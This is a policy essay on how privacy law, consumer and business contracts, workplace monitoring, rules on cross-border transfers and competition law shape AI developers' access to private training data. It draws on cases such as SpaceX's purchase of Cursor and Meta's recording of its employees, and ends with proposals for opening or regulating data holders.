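Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. The two most relevant here are the person's consent and the company's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the person's interests. The company must also collect data for a stated purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one. A bank that records calls to settle disputes cannot simply pass them to an AI developer for training. Health data has stronger protection, and using it usually requires explicit consent or a specific exception in law.

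European data protection rules slow developers but don't stop them from training on personal data. In December 2024 Europe's data protection authorities accepted that legitimate interests could sometimes justify such training. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of its adult users, who could object. Developers still have to write notices, offer a way to refuse and document their reasoning, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

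The European Commission has proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus that would loosen the rules. Its original text would add to the GDPR a statement that developing AI can count as a legitimate interest, which would reduce the legal risk of training. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the package would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used the right to see their own data to defend their working conditions. Workers could use the same right to find out whether an employer had given their records to an AI developer. Narrowing that right would therefore also remove a check on training data, one that costs the state very little.

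Privacy law is weakest after training, because a developer cannot cleanly remove one person's records from a finished model. The US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes ordered companies to delete the models as well as the data, as it did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial recognition on users' pictures. Such an order would cost a frontier developer far more than any likely fine. A regulator would probably hesitate to use it against a model that millions of people depended on.

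### Consumer terms

Companies can often get permission to train by changing their terms of service. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its terms so that it could train models on consumer conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented this as a choice, which existing users had to make by 8 October to keep using the service. Wheeler (2025), who tracks such changes for Open Terms Archive, describes it in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* as a move from opt-in to opt-out. GitHub made a similar change for individual Copilot users on 24 April 2026. *Starlink allows third-party collaborators to use personal information globally* (Duong, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, also began allowing the use of customers' personal information to train AI.

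The default setting strongly affects how much data a company can train on. Suppose a service has 10 million users and one in five ever changes a privacy setting. The company can train on 8 million people's conversations if training is on by default, and on 2 million if it is off. Storage time also affects how much data a company holds. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise, so a steady flow of conversations would build up a store about 60 times larger under the longer limit.

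Data that users give one company may later pass to another. When SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, the consultant Christopher Penn urged customers without a business contract to request deletion of their data before the deal closed. Penn compared the two companies' policies in *Why You Must Delete Your Cursor Data Before the SpaceX/xAI Acquisition* (2026) and found Cursor's significantly stronger on privacy. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks terms, Cursor's current policy allows training on a user's code and prompts unless the user turns on Privacy Mode. A sensible rule would keep data under the terms on which people gave it and require a new owner to ask again before using it for anything broader. This would slow developers that buy data-rich companies but barely affect other companies.

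### Contracts with business customers

Business customers usually get better protection. GitHub's change does not cover its business and enterprise plans, and Anthropic's does not cover customers on its commercial terms or users of its API. The terms of the code editor Zed bar both the company and its AI providers from training on customer data unless the customer opts in. Zed also has agreements under which providers do not keep the data. Some customers set their own rules too. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) forbids staff from using personal Copilot plans with university code unless they turn training off and get written approval.

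A frontier developer can therefore train models on a student's essay or a hobbyist's program more easily than on a law firm's contracts. This slows progress most in the professional fields where public data is limited, and it supports the view that private data is the scarce kind.

No-retention contracts also make misuse harder to detect, because a company that keeps no records cannot search past conversations for coordinated copying of its model or for someone planning a cyberattack. A better contract would forbid training and let the provider keep, for a limited time, only the conversations that an abuse detector has flagged. Cursor's terms already contain an exception of this kind.

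### Recording people at work

In April 2026 Reuters reported that Meta would record its American employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots, to train AI agents. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) quotes a memo telling staff they could help "simply by doing their daily work". The software runs only on certain work-related apps and websites. According to AESOP Academy (2026), the recordings should help with tasks that models still do poorly, such as choosing the right item from a drop-down menu. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta's chief technology officer described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them.

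Such programmes could produce a lot of data quickly. Recording ten thousand employees for one month would produce more than 800 years of work experience. Forethought estimated that a good learning method might need about 300 years for one occupation. Meta's staff cover only some occupations, though, and recordings of software engineers would not teach a model nursing.

Legal limits on workplace monitoring vary by location. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor cited by AESOP Academy, told Reuters that American federal law sets essentially no limit on workplace surveillance. Doolpa's *Meta Launches MCI* (2026) says Meta left its EU staff out of the programme because local law would forbid it. Under the GDPR, an employee's consent rarely counts as freely given, because refusing an employer is risky, and in countries such as Germany a works council can block monitoring software. In Britain, TechRadar's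 *UK government could force bosses to consult employees* reported in August 2026 that ministers were asking whether employers should have to consult staff before monitoring them. Hodge's *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (2026) found the question still open in December.

A duty to consult would slow a developer by weeks or months, but it might improve the data by revealing which recordings staff would try to game. The duty would be more useful if employers had to say explicitly that they wanted the recordings for training, because people might accept monitoring that protects customer accounts and still object to helping to train a system that may replace them.

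People paid to write training data have also complained. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, its platform for AI trainers. noyb alleges extensive tracking by third parties, invasive biometric identity checks and unanswered requests for data (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*). Regulators have not yet ruled. If noyb won, expert data from Europe would become somewhat more expensive, but most vendors could comply by monitoring their workers less.

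### Moving data across borders

Companies that send Europeans' personal data abroad need a legal safeguard. Many use standard contractual clauses, contract terms approved by the European Commission. Cursor relied on them to process British and European users' data on American servers, according to Equal Experts' *Cursor*. In 2025, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million over access from China to European users' data. Since 2025, the United States has barred companies from selling sensitive data in bulk to China, such as health records on more than 10,000 Americans. China reviews exports of data it considers important.

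Limits on data transfers control the movement of records much better than the movement of what a model learns from them. A developer can rent chips in Frankfurt, train there on European hospital data and move the finished parameters to California. It would then have to show that nobody could extract patients' details from the model, but that may be easier than getting permission to export the records. The limits therefore make a developer spread its training across several regions. This is inconvenient for a company that wants one huge pretraining run, but much less so for one that uses private data only in short fine-tuning runs.

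### Will private data be a lasting advantage?

Depue thinks frontier models have felt alike because developers trained them on much the same internet. Developers can all buy the same chips but not the same private records, so he expects their models to diverge as their data does. He also expects the last pieces of data about a job to be worth the most, because a system that does 99% of the job still needs a person beside it, and the data that gets it to 100% removes the need to pay that person.

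SpaceX's behaviour fits this view. Axios reports that SpaceX leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, its competitors in AI. It has not shown the same willingness to share data, and it paid $60 billion for Cursor. Lazarus (2026) reports in *SpaceX' surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition* that SpaceX said in its stock market listing filing that Cursor's data would improve Grok's training. An analyst told her that the purchase also ensured no rival would own Cursor. The price is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cursor also had $4 billion in annualised revenue and SpaceX paid with shares that had just risen steeply.

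AI companies also guard information about the data they buy. After Meta took a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, several of Meta's competitors mostly stopped using Scale, because they did not want Meta to see which data they valued most.

But rivals can erode the advantage of private data by distilling a model's answers or buying the same expert tasks. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sells to the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to reinforcement learning environments did much to improve their models. Interaction data is harder to buy, but Grok 4.5 did not overtake the largest models despite trillions of tokens of it. Data also goes out of date. Depue himself says the type of data developers need shifts constantly. A log of people correcting a 2024 model's mistakes is of little use if the new model no longer makes them.

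The advantage may also go to someone other than the AI companies. A reader who replied to Depue argued that businesses with rare knowledge would insist that AI suppliers retain none of their data, and would switch at the first sign that a supplier was getting around this rule. The reader pointed out that many publishers now regret their early licences with OpenAI, and would prefer models that learn on the job inside a customer's own systems without sending anything back to the developer. Depue wants developers to persuade important companies to stop deleting old records, even before anyone is ready to buy them.

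A company's advantage will most likely last as long as it keeps its users. Cursor's records of last year's edits will lose value, but a rival without customers cannot start the five-hour cycle. This favours companies with popular products, and competition law can affect that advantage.

### What competition law could do

Authorities reviewing a merger can restrict how the buyer uses the acquired data. In 2020 the European Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, on condition that Google kept Fitbit's health data out of its advertising business for ten years. An authority could similarly let an AI company buy a coding tool but forbid it to train its general models on the tool's records.

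The Cursor deal shows how little time there is to impose such a condition. SpaceX announced the purchase on 16 June 2026. *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (SatNews, 2026) reported that regulatory steps were complete by mid-August, and *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) reported the deal final on 15 August. By then Grok 4.5, trained with Cursor's data, had been on sale for more than a month under a partnership between the two companies, and an authority that blocked the merger could not have removed the data. Reviews would have to cover data partnerships as well as purchases. They would also have to cover stakes without voting rights, such as Meta's in Scale AI, which can escape the usual American merger filing.

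OpenAI, a competitor, reacted faster than any authority. On 28 August it announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, proposing 12 November as the cut-off. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, since Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI also sells a competing coding tool, so its reasons may not all be about contracts, and the decision mainly hurt programmers who used its models through Cursor.

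Authorities could also limit exclusive deals. Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies and signs exclusive contracts with them. Exclusivity helps a start-up that needs one dependable buyer, but if a few rich developers had exclusive contracts with every good medical vendor, a newcomer could not build a medical model at any price. Capping exclusive rights at about a year would still give the first buyer a head start. Competition authorities usually have to show market power before imposing such a cap, which would be difficult today in a market with 35 young vendors.

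The strongest measure is to make a company share its data. An American judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in September 2025 he ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its search index and user-interaction data. Google appealed. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest search engines to offer rivals anonymised data on queries and clicks. Neither measure was designed for AI training, but an authority could draft a similar order for conversation logs.

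### Sharing weakens concentration and speeds followers

Suppose one leading developer has 100 units of interaction data in some field and five followers have 20 each, with no overlap. If an authority made them pool the data, each would have 200 units. Suppose also that this data behaves roughly like text in the Chinchilla formula, where the penalty for having too little data is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.28. Before pooling, each follower's penalty is 57% higher than the leader's. Pooling cuts the followers' penalties by 47% and the leader's by 18%, which makes them equal.

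This result is excellent for competition, but a regulator worried about dangerous models would see six developers at the frontier instead of one, all further ahead than before. The leader would also have less reason to collect data carefully if it had to give it away, which might slow progress later. Users would have less privacy, since six companies would hold each user's conversations instead of one. If one of the six released its model's parameters, anyone in the world could benefit.

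Authorities can reduce the conflict between competition and safety by choosing measures that keep data separate instead of spreading it. A Fitbit-style condition weakens the buyer's advantage without giving data to trailing developers. Where sharing seems necessary, an authority could limit it to developers that accept safety and security duties, require them to train inside a secure facility without taking copies, or delay the data's release by a year. A delay would help newcomers learn the basics of a field while leaving the newest and most useful records with the company that collected them. These limits make sharing less useful as a competition remedy, so an authority has to decide whether it worries more about weak competition or about the safety risks of spreading data.

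### China's plan for national datasets

Governments can also try to increase the supply of training data. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration published a plan to build validated AI training datasets by 2028. Stan reports that the plan covers manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving cars and robots.

One reason for Beijing to work on the supply of training data is that little of the web is in Chinese. English makes up nearly half of web content, while Chinese makes up less than Spanish or Japanese. Much of what Chinese people write online also sits inside closed apps. WeChat, the country's main messaging service, and the video app Douyin do not share data with outside developers. Chinese publishers have begun adding bans on AI training as well. American chip controls give Beijing another reason to work on data, an input it controls at home.

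Depue worries that China's government could mobilise data collection nationally in a way that the United States could not. This is plausible for state-owned power companies, hospitals and factories, which the government can order to collect data. It is less plausible for interaction data, because the government would have to make rival private companies hand over their most valuable records, and it has not announced that. The quality of the data is also uncertain, since a factory manager given a deadline may deliver a dataset that is large and tidy but useless. Commercial vendors are growing too. According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese investors are trying to set up competitors to Surge and Mercor that would sell to local developers at lower prices.

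If the plan works, it will weaken chip controls in the private-data case, because Chinese developers will have good records in fields where American developers have none.

### American proposals to open private data

*Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, published by the think tank IFP in September 2025, takes a different approach. It argues that the world has plenty of data but that owners won't share it, because anyone who sells a copy of their data loses control of it and gains a competitor who can resell it.

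IFP proposes "attribution-based control", under which an AI system would have to let data owners decide which of its answers their data supports, and let users decide which sources contribute to the answers they get. Developers could build a model from separate parts, each trained on one owner's data inside secure hardware, or leave the documents in the owner's database and have the model consult them when it answers. A hospital could then earn a fee each time its records helped with a diagnosis, and could withdraw later. IFP wants the defence research agency DARPA to build a prototype, the National Science Foundation to subsidise early users, and the standards agency NIST to write the technical rules.

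The size of the opportunity is uncertain. IFP compares the few hundred terabytes used to train a leading model with 180 zettabytes of data worldwide, about a billion times more. But the larger figure resembles well-known forecasts of everything people and machines create or copy in one year, including streamed video and sensor readings that nobody keeps. The useful part is far smaller, though surely much larger than the public web. IFP is also optimistic about computing overhead. Secure hardware adds little, but computing directly on encrypted data is still far too slow for a large model.

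Other groups would start with public data. FAI, another think tank, proposes a US Data Accelerator to prepare the federal government's own data for training. FAS, a science policy group, recommends grants of $1 million to $5 million to plan new life-science datasets, followed by larger grants. These proposals avoid most ownership disputes, but a life-science programme would need graded access from the start for any data involving dangerous pathogens.

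All these proposals aim to speed up AI development, and attribution-based control could also make AI easier to govern. Data owners lose their influence when they sell copies, but if they could switch off their part of a model, they would keep that influence and could use it if a developer broke safety rules. However, a developer would presumably build its general model on data that nobody could withdraw, so switching off a hospital's part would make the model worse at medicine without affecting its coding and hacking skills.

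### Could a regulator use data holders as it uses chip makers?

Sastry and colleagues judged compute easy to govern because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by few companies. Private data meets these criteria better than public text does, but how well depends on who holds it.

| Property | Conversations and edits held by AI companies | Expert tasks sold by vendors | Hospital and business records |
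|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Partly, because privacy terms reveal which products collect it | Partly, through invoices | Hardly at all |
| Excludable | Yes, apart from theft and distillation | Only until the vendor sells to others | Yes |
| Quantifiable | Tokens are easy to count, but their value isn't | Tasks and prices are easy to count | Formats differ too much |
| Few holders | Yes | A few large vendors, but new ones start easily | No |

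Interaction data looks the most promising to regulate, because so few companies hold it. Regulators can license Nvidia's chip sales, but an AI company that trains on its own users' conversations makes no sale to license. Regulators would have to limit what the company does with its own records.

It could still attach useful conditions, starting with confidential reports on the interaction data used in training. It could pay special attention to products that professional security testers use, because training on records of successful attacks makes a model better at hacking. It could also have the power to temporarily suspend training on user data if a model showed a dangerous new ability. Privacy regulators in Europe can already legally demand records of this data, though few of their staff know how frontier models work.

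Vendors are more like chip makers because they sell to others. Besides checking who their customers are, they could need a licence to sell tasks in sensitive fields abroad, as Nvidia does for its best chips. If SemiAnalysis is right about Surge, such a rule would immediately affect some of China's leading developers. But a chip factory takes years and billions of dollars to copy, while Mercor grew from nothing to $2 billion in annualised revenue in about three years. Chinese developers could turn to new vendors at home, or evade the licence rule in the same ways as customer checks. OpenAI and xAI are also building their own teams of experts, which a rule on sales would not cover. Licences on expert data might therefore delay a foreign developer by a year or two in fields where good experts are rare, such as virology or chip design, and by much less in coding.
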